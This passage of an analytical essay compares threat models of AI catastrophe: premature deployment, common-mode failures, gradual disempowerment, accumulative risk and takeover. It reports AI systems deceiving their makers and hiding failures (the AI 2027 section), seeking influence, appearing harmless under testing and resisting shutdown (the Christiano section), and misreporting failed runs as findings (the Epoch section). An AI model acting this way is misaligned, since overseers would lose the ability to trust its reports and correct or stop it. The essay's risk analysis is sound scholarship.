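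None of these requires an AI with a hidden plan. Ordinary mistakes would be enough, and so would what Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, calls "bounded misalignment" in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay on the blog Windows on Theory. An AI with this fault may exploit a loophole in its instructions or ignore a common-sense limit to finish a task, but it does not secretly work towards an unrelated goal. Barak's impression is that current models fail in this way, and that such failures could still be extremely harmful in high-stakes settings.

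### Three things people may not understand

Someone who deploys AI without understanding it may not know how it works internally, how often and how badly it fails, or how its wide use affects society. Learning about one of these does not necessarily help them understand the others.

Nobody can fully explain why a large neural network gives the answers it does, but that alone does not make its use premature. Doctors gave general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing exactly how they worked, but they knew from experience how often patients came to harm.

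Comparable experience with AI is harder to get. Tests before release often fail to predict how a model will behave in real use, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap. This can happen even with a fairly simple system. The software company Epic supplied hospitals with a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so in testing the tool had partly been detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe the case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

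Even if a model's failure rate is tiny and well known, its wide use could change society in ways nobody foresaw. In a later post on their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the popularity of AI companions and the harm done by flattering chatbots surprised most observers. But the election manipulation that many people had predicted did not happen. No laboratory test of a single model could have established these outcomes in advance, because they depended on how millions of people responded.

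### Adoption and reliability in late 2026

People have adopted AI quickly. Barak puts the number of people using ChatGPT at nearly a billion. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the deployment of agents, which are AI systems that act on other software instead of only producing text, rose sharply during 2025, and that their autonomy also increased. The open-source agent OpenClaw and its offshoots then became the fastest-growing open-source projects in history, while ways of governing agents were only beginning to emerge. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold.

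Rapid adoption is dangerous only if the systems still fail in ways their users do not yet expect. The best models of late 2026 are no longer mediocre. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 nearly as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. It still falls well short in places, but Mollick says simple errors and hallucinations no longer explain the gaps, which makes them harder to describe. They may also be harder for users to notice.

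Marcus's other adjective, "unreliable", has held up better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six leading models on 11 tasks from its own work, including graphic design, data tools and research planning. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) explains that each model received about as much background information as a new employee would, and had one attempt at each task without human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported averages of 82% for Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

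One of the October failures shows why such errors are easy to miss. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The report looked competent, and a manager who read only its conclusions would have been misled about what the models could do.

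Epoch's study is limited evidence because it covers a single small organisation and, unlike a real office, didn't let the AI ask questions or try again. Epoch also removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably, so the average leaves out work that AI already does well. The Remote Labor Index is a broader test in which AI agents attempt real freelance projects and human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. When the index began in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. That is very fast improvement, but Fable 5.2 still fell below the standard on nearly three in five projects.

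More capable models are not necessarily more consistent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found only small improvements in overall reliability across models released over 24 months. Larger models generally did better on safety and on judging their own confidence, but were often less consistent from one run to the next. The tests predate the models of late 2026, so they may overstate how unreliable current models are.

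Knowledge of a particular model's failures also goes out of date quickly. Within a month of Epoch's October results, both leading models had successors. By the time researchers learn where a model fails, many of its users may have moved to the next one.

Barak would answer that people learn through wide use. Under what he calls iterative deployment, companies release each advanced model widely, and millions of users and independent researchers discover faults that might stay hidden inside a laboratory. This is a serious objection to the first premise, because wide adoption also speeds up learning. But it works best for faults that are frequent and individually small. Within hours, users can find a fault that spoils one answer in a thousand, whereas they cannot learn safely from a fault that appears once in several years and affects everyone at the same moment.

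### Whether AI gets access to things that matter

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the second premise. They compiled about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about individuals, such as estimating the risk that a defendant will reoffend or that a child will suffer abuse. Most relied on simple, decades-old methods, and none used modern language-model technology. They conclude that safety concerns already greatly slow the adoption of AI in high-stakes uses, often through regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration. Because engineers could not let self-driving cars learn by crashing, the cars took more than two decades to develop.

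They also distinguish trying AI from relying on it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Electric power spread in a similar way. Its effect didn't appear in productivity figures until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factories had to be rebuilt around it.

The AI Futures Project, best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress to superintelligence, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. Its main evidence is that individuals adopt chatbots without waiting for their institutions. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool while its doctors type treatment plans into ChatGPT. The reply cites 2024 studies in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and the share of legal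 professionals using AI had risen from 19% to 79% in a year. It also cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and contracts worth $800 million between the US Defense Department and four AI companies.

Hours of use may be a poor measure of influence. When the US government announced new tariffs in 2025, reporters noticed that the rates matched a formula that four popular AI models had recommended when asked how to set tariffs. The government denied using AI, but if an official had used it, a single short conversation could have affected trade with much of the world while adding almost nothing to total hours of use.

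Narayanan and Kapoor say the reply mostly doesn't address their argument. This is partly because one side counts systems that institutions have formally put in charge of decisions, while the other counts people who consult a chatbot but still make the decisions themselves. The survey figures may also exaggerate dependence, since a doctor who asked a chatbot one question could count as a user.

Having a person make the final decision gives some protection, but often less than it appears to. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. A doctor at the end of a long shift may likewise leave a chatbot's mistakes uncorrected, and the chatbot would then be influencing patients' care in a way that no regulator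 had approved.

How much slow adoption would help depends on the type of disaster. If a single badly run weapons system could start a war, caution at every other institution would not prevent it. But thousands of hospitals or power stations could fail together only if thousands of them had already handed important work to AI, so the caution Narayanan and Kapoor describe offers real protection against that kind of disaster. They agree with the premature-deployment account that AI's risks arise mainly when people deploy it, but they doubt that people will deploy it prematurely where the stakes are highest.

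### Failures that happen together

Suppose 10,000 sites, such as hospitals, use AI for essential work, and each has a 0.001 chance of failing on any given day. On average, ten sites will fail each day. If the failures are independent, 30 or more sites would fail on the same day only about once in 11,000 years. Neighbouring hospitals could take the patients from those that failed.

Now suppose that all 10,000 sites run the same model, and that they fail only when a shared trigger occurs, such as a faulty update. The trigger has the same daily chance of 0.001. The average is still ten failures a day, but on 999 days in 1,000 no site fails. On the remaining day every site fails, so no neighbour can help. This is a common-mode failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a component.

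| Arrangement of the 10,000 sites | Average failures per day | How often all fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 10 | Practically never |
| One model, one shared trigger | 10 | About once in 1,000 days |
| One model, but only a tenth of each site's risk is shared | 10 | About once in 10,000 days, or 27 years |
| Two models with separate triggers, 5,000 sites each | 10 | About once in a million days, or 2,700 years |

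Even if nine-tenths of the risk is independent, the remaining tenth can cause a total failure within a working lifetime. Splitting the sites between two models makes a total failure very rare, but one half of the sites or the other would still fail about every 500 days.

No site can discover the danger from its own records, because a 0.001 chance of failure looks the same whether or not the other sites fail on the same day. A long trial may not reveal it either, since there is a 37% chance that the shared trigger will not occur in 1,000 days. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes the same problem in finance, where a group of agents built on one model might exceed the risk a bank can tolerate even though each agent looks acceptable alone.

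*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) reports that an executive at the insurance broker Aon said insurers may be able to absorb one client's large loss but cannot easily price losses that hit many clients at once when an AI provider fails. A security hole in one provider's systems would be enough to cause such a failure, without any outside event like a hurricane.

Existing models share many of their errors, even when different companies make them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Across another set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, and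 so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. As models become more accurate, the errors they still make may therefore overlap more.

To see the effect on people, Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which employers used AI to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers who each picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.3%. No employer did anything unusual, and none could have seen the pattern from its own decisions.

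Forecasts show a similar overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together perfectly. Shared training data from the internet is a likely cause. The exact figures are less certain because some of the models may have already seen the answers to some questions.

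*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises a more basic difficulty. Whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from unrelated models, and even unrelated models will tend to get easy questions right and hard ones wrong. Kim and colleagues partly avoid this problem by looking only at questions that both models got wrong, but some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people might choose them too. Why models agree matters a good deal for deciding whether a more varied set would be safer, but less for estimating the damage, because if hospitals all fail on the same hard case, the harm is the same whatever the reason.

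Insurers who buy software from different vendors may still unknowingly rely on the same underlying model, as *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out. Even separately written versions of an ordinary program can fail together, as Knight and Leveson found in an older experiment that *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) describes. Using one AI to check another has a related weakness. When Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too.

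Sharing a model does have an advantage, because one correction can repair it for everyone. In the example, a lasting repair after the first total failure would prevent the second. But the first failure might be bad enough to be a catastrophe, and the system that delivers the repair to everyone could also deliver a faulty update.

British financial authorities already treat shared dependence on a few AI providers as a possible threat to the whole financial system, according to *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026). A bank cannot remove that dependence with its own controls, just as one hospital in the example could not prevent the others from failing.

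### Stopping the harm and switching the system off

A shared failure would do limited damage if people noticed it at once and returned to their old methods. The last two premises are reasons they might not.

Some failures happen too fast for people to intervene. During the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within an hour. Regulators then introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as evidence that society can regulate dangerous automation when it appears. But the new rules came after the crash, and stock exchanges can stop for a few minutes without killing anyone, which is not true of many other systems, such as those in an intensive-care ward.

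Other failures can do damage slowly because nobody notices them and responds. For example, many insurers might use a language model that reports a customer's threat to sue as a lawsuit already filed. Nothing would visibly break, and the error could distort accounts for months.

Repairs also take time. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from security patches that had not yet reached users. Publishing a repair can therefore show attackers what to exploit before it reaches users. If the fault is in a downloadable model, its developer cannot recall every copy.

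People may also find it hard to go back to working without AI. In one clinical study that Bengio and colleagues cite, doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6% lower after three months of working with AI support. The loss is modest and comes from a single study, but three months is a short time. After ten years, some staff would never have learned to do the work unaided, and the hospital might no longer employ enough people to do it.

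Dependence on a model makes it hard to withdraw when someone discovers a dangerous fault. If 10,000 hospitals rely on one model and a regulator bans it overnight, the ban itself causes the common-mode failure. The regulator may therefore leave the faulty model running because withdrawing it looks worse. Convenience can also keep a faulty model in use when the stakes are lower. The AI Futures Project recalls that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update in 2025. Its owner took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept using it to check facts.

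Dependence is a matter of degree, though. An organisation that keeps trained staff, a second supplier and a rehearsed plan can withdraw a model much more easily than one that has given up all three. These precautions cost money even when nothing goes wrong, and competitors without them will look more efficient until there is a failure.

### What would carry an accident as far as extinction

Even if all five premises are true, the result could be far from extinction. A faulty AI does not resist repair. Operators can cut its power, improvise and call for help from places that never adopted it. Even if all 10,000 hospitals closed for a week, most people would not need one that week. An accident could kill nearly everyone only if it started something that continued after the AI had stopped.

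Few things fit that description. A nuclear war does, because fires and famine would follow the explosions, and so does a contagious pathogen. A long collapse of electricity, food and transport might qualify if it also destroyed the means of repair, but it would have to reach nearly every region and last for months. The correlated errors in multiple-choice tests and job applications are evidence for the third premise, but they are far from being evidence that such a collapse is likely.

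The nuclear path needs only one system, rather than many at once, to fail at the wrong moment, if that system has access to weapons or to the officials who control them. Marcus had this case in mind with his fool who holds the nuclear codes. The risk therefore depends mainly on how much authority a few governments give to AI, and figures on its use by doctors, lawyers or biologists are little help in judging that.

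Barak guesses that if advanced AI turns out very badly, the cause will probably be a "hot mess", a combination of several problems that would each be survivable alone. In his example, the public blames AI for job losses, and a terrorist group then uses AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The US government panics and reserves the newest models for national security and AI research. China starts its own secret programme. Each country hears rumours about the other's progress, and eventually one believes it has a temporary advantage and strikes first.

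Here a modest AI incident helps to cause a war that kills far more people than the incident did. The mechanism is plausible, and Barak compares it to the outbreak of the First World War, which no participant intended to become a four-year global conflict. But the AI is only part of the cause, because frightened governments make the fatal decisions, much as terrorists do in Marcus's version. A defender of the premature-deployment account can count such a war as a consequence of careless deployment, but must then admit that the outcome depends as much on diplomacy as on the AI's reliability.

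An existential catastrophe could also come without mass death. Some writers fear that ordinary adoption could cause one through gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people, without any dramatic accident. Another possible route to catastrophe starts inside AI companies, which already use their models to help build the next ones. Barak counts this among the high-stakes uses in which bounded misalignment could do great harm. He expects misalignment to either grow or shrink as each system helps to make its successor, because it is unlikely to stay the same. To use invented figures, if it grew by 20% with each generation, it would be about six times as great after ten generations, and if it shrank by 20%, about a tenth would remain. Barak is optimistic that developers can make it shrink, but he warns that failures can more easily go unnoticed in closed environments.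 A company that relied too early on AI systems it did not understand to do its research could produce the misaligned superintelligence that the takeover account describes.

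## Accounts that lie between the two

Premature deployment and takeover can be two stages of one catastrophe, as several published threat models describe. Others describe a slow loss of control that fits neither account, because the AI may do exactly what its owners ask.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives two reasons why economies, cultures and governments mostly serve human interests. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also need people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas, so a ruler or company that treats people too badly eventually suffers for it. AI that can replace people would remove the second reason and weaken the first. This would happen if employers, officials and consumers kept choosing AI because it was cheaper or better, even if no AI planned it or sought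 power.

The argument starts with the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and workers' pay has stayed near 60% of it for more than a century. People therefore decide most of what businesses produce, and can do so mainly because they earn money from work. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, workers moved to others. AI that could do nearly all mental work would leave them few tasks to move to.

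Competition would push firms in this direction even if their managers had doubts. A company that requires human approval for each decision may lose to a faster rival that doesn't. Employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for software. Workers who expect AI to take over a skill have less reason to learn it, which makes it easier for AI to replace them. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising pay would not show that workers were safe.

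People could lose influence without becoming poorer. As an invented example, suppose people start with all the income in an economy, and total income then grows by 20% a year while human income grows by 5%. After 20 years, people would have about 2.7 times their original income but only 7% of the total. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It could become absolute if businesses run by AI outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so that many people could no longer afford necessities.

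Culture has had a similar safeguard. Ideas have always needed human minds to spread, so an ideology that destroyed all its followers would disappear with them. If AI can write, recommend and respond to ideas, a harmful one could survive without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted its conversations online, journalists wrote about them, and the text became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour even in models from other companies. This is evidence that a pattern of behaviour can pass between models through human culture. But Sydney did little damage and people did most of the spreading, so it is weak evidence that people are losing control of that culture.

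The state depends on people too. Governments that rely on oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens than governments that rely on taxes, and income from AI companies could have the same effect. Police and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, or stand aside while others overthrow a government. Automated forces might do neither, and AI surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it grew. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to advise them, draft laws and explain what existing laws meant.

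Government can regulate business and public opinion can restrain government, but influence also runs the other way. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape both policy and public attitudes. Kulveit and colleagues fear that if people lost influence over one of these systems, they would be more likely to lose it over the others. They think human extinction could follow, because keeping people alive and well takes resources that AI-run organisations could use for something else. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

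In the premature-deployment account, AI causes harm by failing in ways its users did not foresee, whereas gradual disempowerment can happen because AI works well. A perfectly reliable system would displace people sooner than an unreliable one, since customers would have less reason to keep human staff as a precaution.

### Whether owners would lose control

Critics reply that the economic argument neglects ownership. If AI did all the work, wages would disappear, but income would go to the people who own the AI and other capital. An AI has no property unless the law grants it some. Competition does not obviously require such a law, because an owner can let an AI run a business unsupervised and still collect the profits. Even if AIs earned wages, competition between easily made copies could push their pay down to the cost of running them. Governments could also tax them. If AIs earned 90%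 of all income and governments took half of it for their citizens, people would still receive 55%.

People with money would also keep some influence over culture, since they would choose what to read and watch. The critics also doubt that the people at the top would let themselves lose power. A few dozen people run the governments and companies that matter most in AI. With truthful and aligned AI advisers, they would receive clear warnings, and such a small group could probably agree to change course. On this view, gradual disempowerment without misalignment would leave a small elite in charge rather than make every human powerless.

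Handing over decisions may also sometimes be a gain, because people can be selfish, ignorant and slow. A patient who lets a surgeon operate gives up control of each cut but is more likely to recover, which is what they want. AI that understood people's interests and honestly pursued them might likewise give people more control over the results that matter, and refusing its help could be a serious mistake.

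Kulveit and colleagues had already answered some of this. Redistribution solves the economic problem by making citizens dependent on the state when the state no longer depends on them for taxes or labour. The 55% in the example lasts only as long as the government chooses to collect and share it. Ownership has not always protected power either. England's landed aristocracy was in a strong position at the start of the Industrial Revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs. This shows that one group of owners can lose its position, but because the aristocrats lost to other people, it doesn't show whether all human owners could.

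The comparison with a surgeon depends on whose interests the AI serves. A patient can choose another surgeon, but a company or government will probably decide what the most powerful AI is aligned to. That AI could serve the institution perfectly without helping anyone else, and weaker AI may already have reduced the institution's need for ordinary people.

The critics make a good case that people would remain the legal owners, but a weaker one that most people would keep any influence. Even in their more hopeful outcome, billions of people would depend on the goodwill of a few. Whether that is an existential catastrophe depends on whether humanity still has power over its future when only a handful of people hold that power.

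Critics and defenders also disagree about how much a gradual pace helps. Critics argue that it gives people years to study the process, and that AI could help them respond. They add that a halfway state, in which AI neither seeks power nor quite serves people, may not last. Millions of fast AI researchers might solve the remaining problems of alignment, or they might be misaligned enough to sabotage the work, in which case the takeover account would apply. The extra time is an advantage over a sudden takeover only if people respond while they still have the votes or money to enforce a change.

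### Small harms that add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) sorts existential risks by how the harm builds up. A decisive risk comes from one abrupt, enormous event, such as a superintelligence seizing control. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Climate change has a similar structure, since each emission has almost no effect but their combined effect can be irreversible.

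Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with an imagined world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of all wealth. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Attackers then use AI to cut the power on three continents. Financial markets crash, people riot, and distrust prevents governments from working together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

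One objection to this scenario is that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more connected, as Covid-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. These connections explain how a collapse could spread so far, but not why it would be permanent. They also let unaffected regions send help. Covid-19 is an awkward example because most of the disrupted economies and supply chains recovered.

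*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes more precisely how separate harms could make each other worse. A polycrisis is a set of crises that together do more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. Bales breaks the argument into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these harms will interact, and the result will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

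In Bales's model, no single actor dominates the world at the start, change stays slow enough for people to follow, and no AI pursues its goals without limit. These assumptions exclude much of what the takeover account relies on, so the harms come from misuse, accidents and broad social changes such as unemployment.

They interact mainly by weakening society's ability to respond. Suppose that a country can deal with ten serious emergencies a year, and that cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents, unemployment and new weapons would each cause three. Any one of them alone would be manageable. Together they produce 15 emergencies, five more than the country can handle. If the strain reduces its capacity to eight, seven go unresolved. (These figures are invented.)

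Bales gives several reasons to expect such strain. Inequality can cause unrest, and repeated disasters can exhaust institutions and the public, as Covid-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peak. Wealthy people may not notice the damage, because a failure that closes a public hospital matters less to someone who uses a private one. Disinformation can prevent everyone else from agreeing on the cause.

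Bales acknowledges that the step from a polycrisis to an existential catastrophe is less certain. One possible route is a permanent concentration of power in a few people or states. Another is that organisations hand decisions to AI systems that pursue narrow or badly chosen targets, such as economic output at the expense of well-being. The third is an AI takeover, which a polycrisis could make easier. AI systems that already run much of the government and the army need less ability to seize the rest, and a society in crisis is less likely to notice or resist. Someone who thinks a takeover is far-fetched today could therefore still think one plausible after ten years of disorder.

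Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to investigate, and deliberately leaves out most of the ways AI could help. Interactions can also reduce harm, as when a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation. The paper therefore gives no basis for estimating how likely such a catastrophe is. Researchers would need evidence that AI adds to emergencies faster than it adds to the capacity to deal with them.

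Neither of these models fits the premature-deployment account neatly, because products that work as intended contribute to both, alongside accidents and faulty systems. A surveillance system that correctly identifies protesters has not malfunctioned, and neither has a program that does an accountant's job or helps a criminal break into a power company. Better testing would remove the faults but would not prevent harm from systems that work.

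### Takeover after wide deployment

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, connected slow loss of control to takeover several years before these papers. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways to fail, one of which can follow the other. Christiano rejects the picture of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone.

In the first, AI becomes very good at whatever people can measure. It is easy to test which message persuades a voter, because the result is visible within days, but much harder to test whether the message helped the voter choose well. AI trained by trial and error will therefore improve faster at persuasion than at giving good advice. Police may use it to reduce reported crime, and discouraging complaints may turn out to work better than preventing burglaries. Companies may use it to raise profits and end up manipulating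 their customers.

At first people notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the systems become too complicated for people to correct without more AI, which also pursues measurable goals. Some countries may slow down, but they fall behind economically and militarily. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because many people really are getting richer. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". Kulveit and colleagues cite the essay as a forerunner of their own work, but in Christiano's account AI pursues a poor substitute for what people want, whereas gradual disempowerment can occur even if each system does what its owner intends.

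In the second kind of failure, an AI seeks influence. It would do well in training because that would help it gain influence later. Once deployed, it would make itself useful and appear harmless, even when tested, and people would give it more to do. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but finds it very plausible that some would appear by default.

There would be failures along the way. An automated company might run off with its customers' money, or a law-enforcement system might resist being switched off. People would learn from these incidents, but if they fixed the small ones quickly, they might never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to justify expensive precautions. The final failure would probably come during a war, natural disaster or major cyberattack, when society could no longer recover from the loss of its automated systems. Influence-seeking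 AIs would then stop cooperating, because they would gain more from controlling what came afterwards than from continuing to cooperate.

This resembles a common-mode failure, but the cause is different. A faulty update causes failures at random, so a long enough trial might reveal it. Influence-seeking systems would fail together because the same crisis gave them all the same opportunity, and a trial in normal conditions would not reproduce that crisis. The machines would also resist repair afterwards. Christiano describes a bloodless version in which military leaders give an order, nothing happens, and their attempts to regain control run into the same problem.

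In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why people could not withdraw AI at that stage. He imagined the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. People would have no other way to get the work done, the AIs could stop anyone who tried to remove them, and almost all the "people" doing anything in the world would be AIs that opposed the removal.

Christiano's story assumes that AI spreads through society for years before it can take over. If AI improves very fast, he expects essentially the same problems to arise inside an AI laboratory instead.

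### A takeover that begins inside a company

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, is close to this faster version. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain month by month. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher.

In the AI 2027 scenario, a company called OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3 by March 2027. Together they do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each sped up 30 times. The company keeps the model in-house. Its safety team sees Agent-3 flatter users and hide evidence of its failures. After Agent-3 is trained further, the team finds fewer such incidents, but it cannot tell whether the model has become more honest or better at lying. People need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one day, so an older model helps to supervise it.

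OpenBrain has promised to share models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment. But it counts only release outside the company as deployment, so the British learn nothing while Agent-3 transforms research. In July the company releases a cheaper version, Agent-3-mini, to the public. Outside evaluators have had it for a week, and their early results suggest that a modified copy could help amateurs make a biological weapon. By August the US president is asking whether it is safe to connect such systems to military command networks.

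According to the summary in TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025), the next and decisive model, Agent-4, becomes misaligned, lies about research into its own workings and trains its successors to be loyal to itself. Researchers discover the deception, but the evidence is not conclusive and China is only months behind, so the people in charge must decide whether to slow down.

The scenario has two endings. In the race ending, development continues and the government deploys the AI throughout the armed forces and policy-making. The AI then persuades officials that national security requires still wider use. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down (AI Futures Project, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, 2026). The 2026 paper presents a later scenario in which OpenBrain has two rivals, each only a month behind, which seemed closer to the real industry at the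 start of that year. With a lead that short, a two-month pause to investigate a suspicious model would put OpenBrain in third place.

Each of the main accounts explains part of the race ending. Agent-4's misalignment begins during training and internal use, before any customer has access to it. It then gains much of its power because officials give it access too early. If they had refused, a sufficiently capable AI might have found another way to gain power, but it would have started with far less.

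COAI's *AI 2027 vs. Reality* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, saw roughly a 50% chance that 2027 would end without even a superhuman AI programmer. By mid-2025 he had moved his median forecast to around 2030, but he did so before the acceleration of 2026, so that revision is a poor guide to what he would forecast now. In *AI 2027*, AI roughly doubles the overall pace of progress by March 2027, which is close to the speed-up METR reported at Anthropic in November 2026. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, but they give little reason to dismiss the scenario as too fast. The mechanism it describes also does not depend on the date, and the story would be just as worrying if it happened in 2032.

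### What fast and slow scenarios assume

Fast and slow scenarios need different explanations for why nobody stops the AI. If one system becomes superintelligent within days or weeks, people have no time to stop it. If the process takes years, people see failures and have chances to intervene, so the scenario needs a reason for them to keep going. The usual explanation is competition between companies or countries, along with lobbying by those who profit and honest doubt about how serious the failures are.

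The scenarios also differ in how capable the AI must be to take over. A system that starts with no resources must defeat everyone by itself, probably through hacking and persuasion. A system that already runs factories, drones and government offices can take over with less ability. Slow scenarios therefore assume stronger competitive pressure to deploy AI, while fast ones assume more capable AI.

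| Scenario | Why people don't stop it | What the AI must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| One AI suddenly becomes superintelligent | They have no time | Defeat humanity from almost nothing |
| A deceptive AI gains official trust during a race | They fear a rival who is months behind | Deceive its makers and persuade officials |
| Influence-seeking AIs wait for a crisis | They need the AIs' work and can't agree on costly precautions | Exploit the crisis with the systems they already run |
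| AI pursues poor measures of what people want | They profit from it, and the harm is hard to see | Its ordinary work, since no seizure of power is necessary |

People who doubt that AI could defeat humanity without first building up power have an argument against only the scenario in the first row. Trust that governments will react to warnings is a reason to doubt the slower scenarios, but hardly a reason to doubt the first.

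It is uncertain how far we can trust governments to respond to the dangers of AI. No country has used nuclear weapons in war since Nagasaki, even when they might have brought a temporary advantage. The danger was obvious and retaliation would have been quick. Countries responded much less firmly to climate change, because fossil fuels were profitable, the damage came decades later, and much of it fell on other people. Governments might respond firmly if an AI attacked a city, but they would probably respond less firmly if AI raised profits while slowly taking over decisions.

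The outcome also depends on how easily misalignment can be repaired. If simple corrections fix each fault for good, the slow scenarios end well, and if they fail visibly, people may become frightened enough to stop. The dangerous case is when each correction works well enough to restore confidence but leaves the underlying problem in place.

### Three hard cases

A single catastrophe can have elements of both accounts, so it is often more useful to ask what would have prevented it than which account it belongs to. The answer differs across three cases.

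| Measure | Superintelligence released before anyone understood it | Weak system given control of weapons | Aligned AIs that leave people without influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the AI the goals its developers intended | Would have prevented it | Would not have prevented a mistake | Already in place |
| Withholding access | Might only have delayed it | Would have prevented it | Would have worked only if nearly everyone did it |
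| Protecting people's political and economic power | Little help | Little help | Would have prevented it, if the protections lasted |

In the first case, a company releases a misaligned superintelligence after a week of testing, and it takes control. The early release might have done no harm if the AI's goals had been right. If the company had held the AI back, the result would have depended on whether it could escape or do its damage through internal use. If it could, the takeover account explains the catastrophe, and the release only affected the timing. If it needed the access that customers gave it, both accounts are correct, and either better alignment or a later release would have prevented the catastrophe. By the rough test of whether a weaker AI would have failed just as badly, this case counts as a takeover. That label is reasonable, but it could lead a regulator to overlook the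 chance to intervene at release.

The weapons case is simpler. An army connects a mediocre system to its missiles, and the system mistakes a flock of birds for an attack and starts a war. Its developers and users all wanted it to tell birds from missiles, so it failed because it lacked competence, not because it had the wrong goals. Keeping it away from the launch controls would have prevented the war, and a human officer with enough time to check might have prevented it too. This is premature deployment, even if the war kills billions. Slower AI progress would not have helped, and a more capable system might have recognised the birds.

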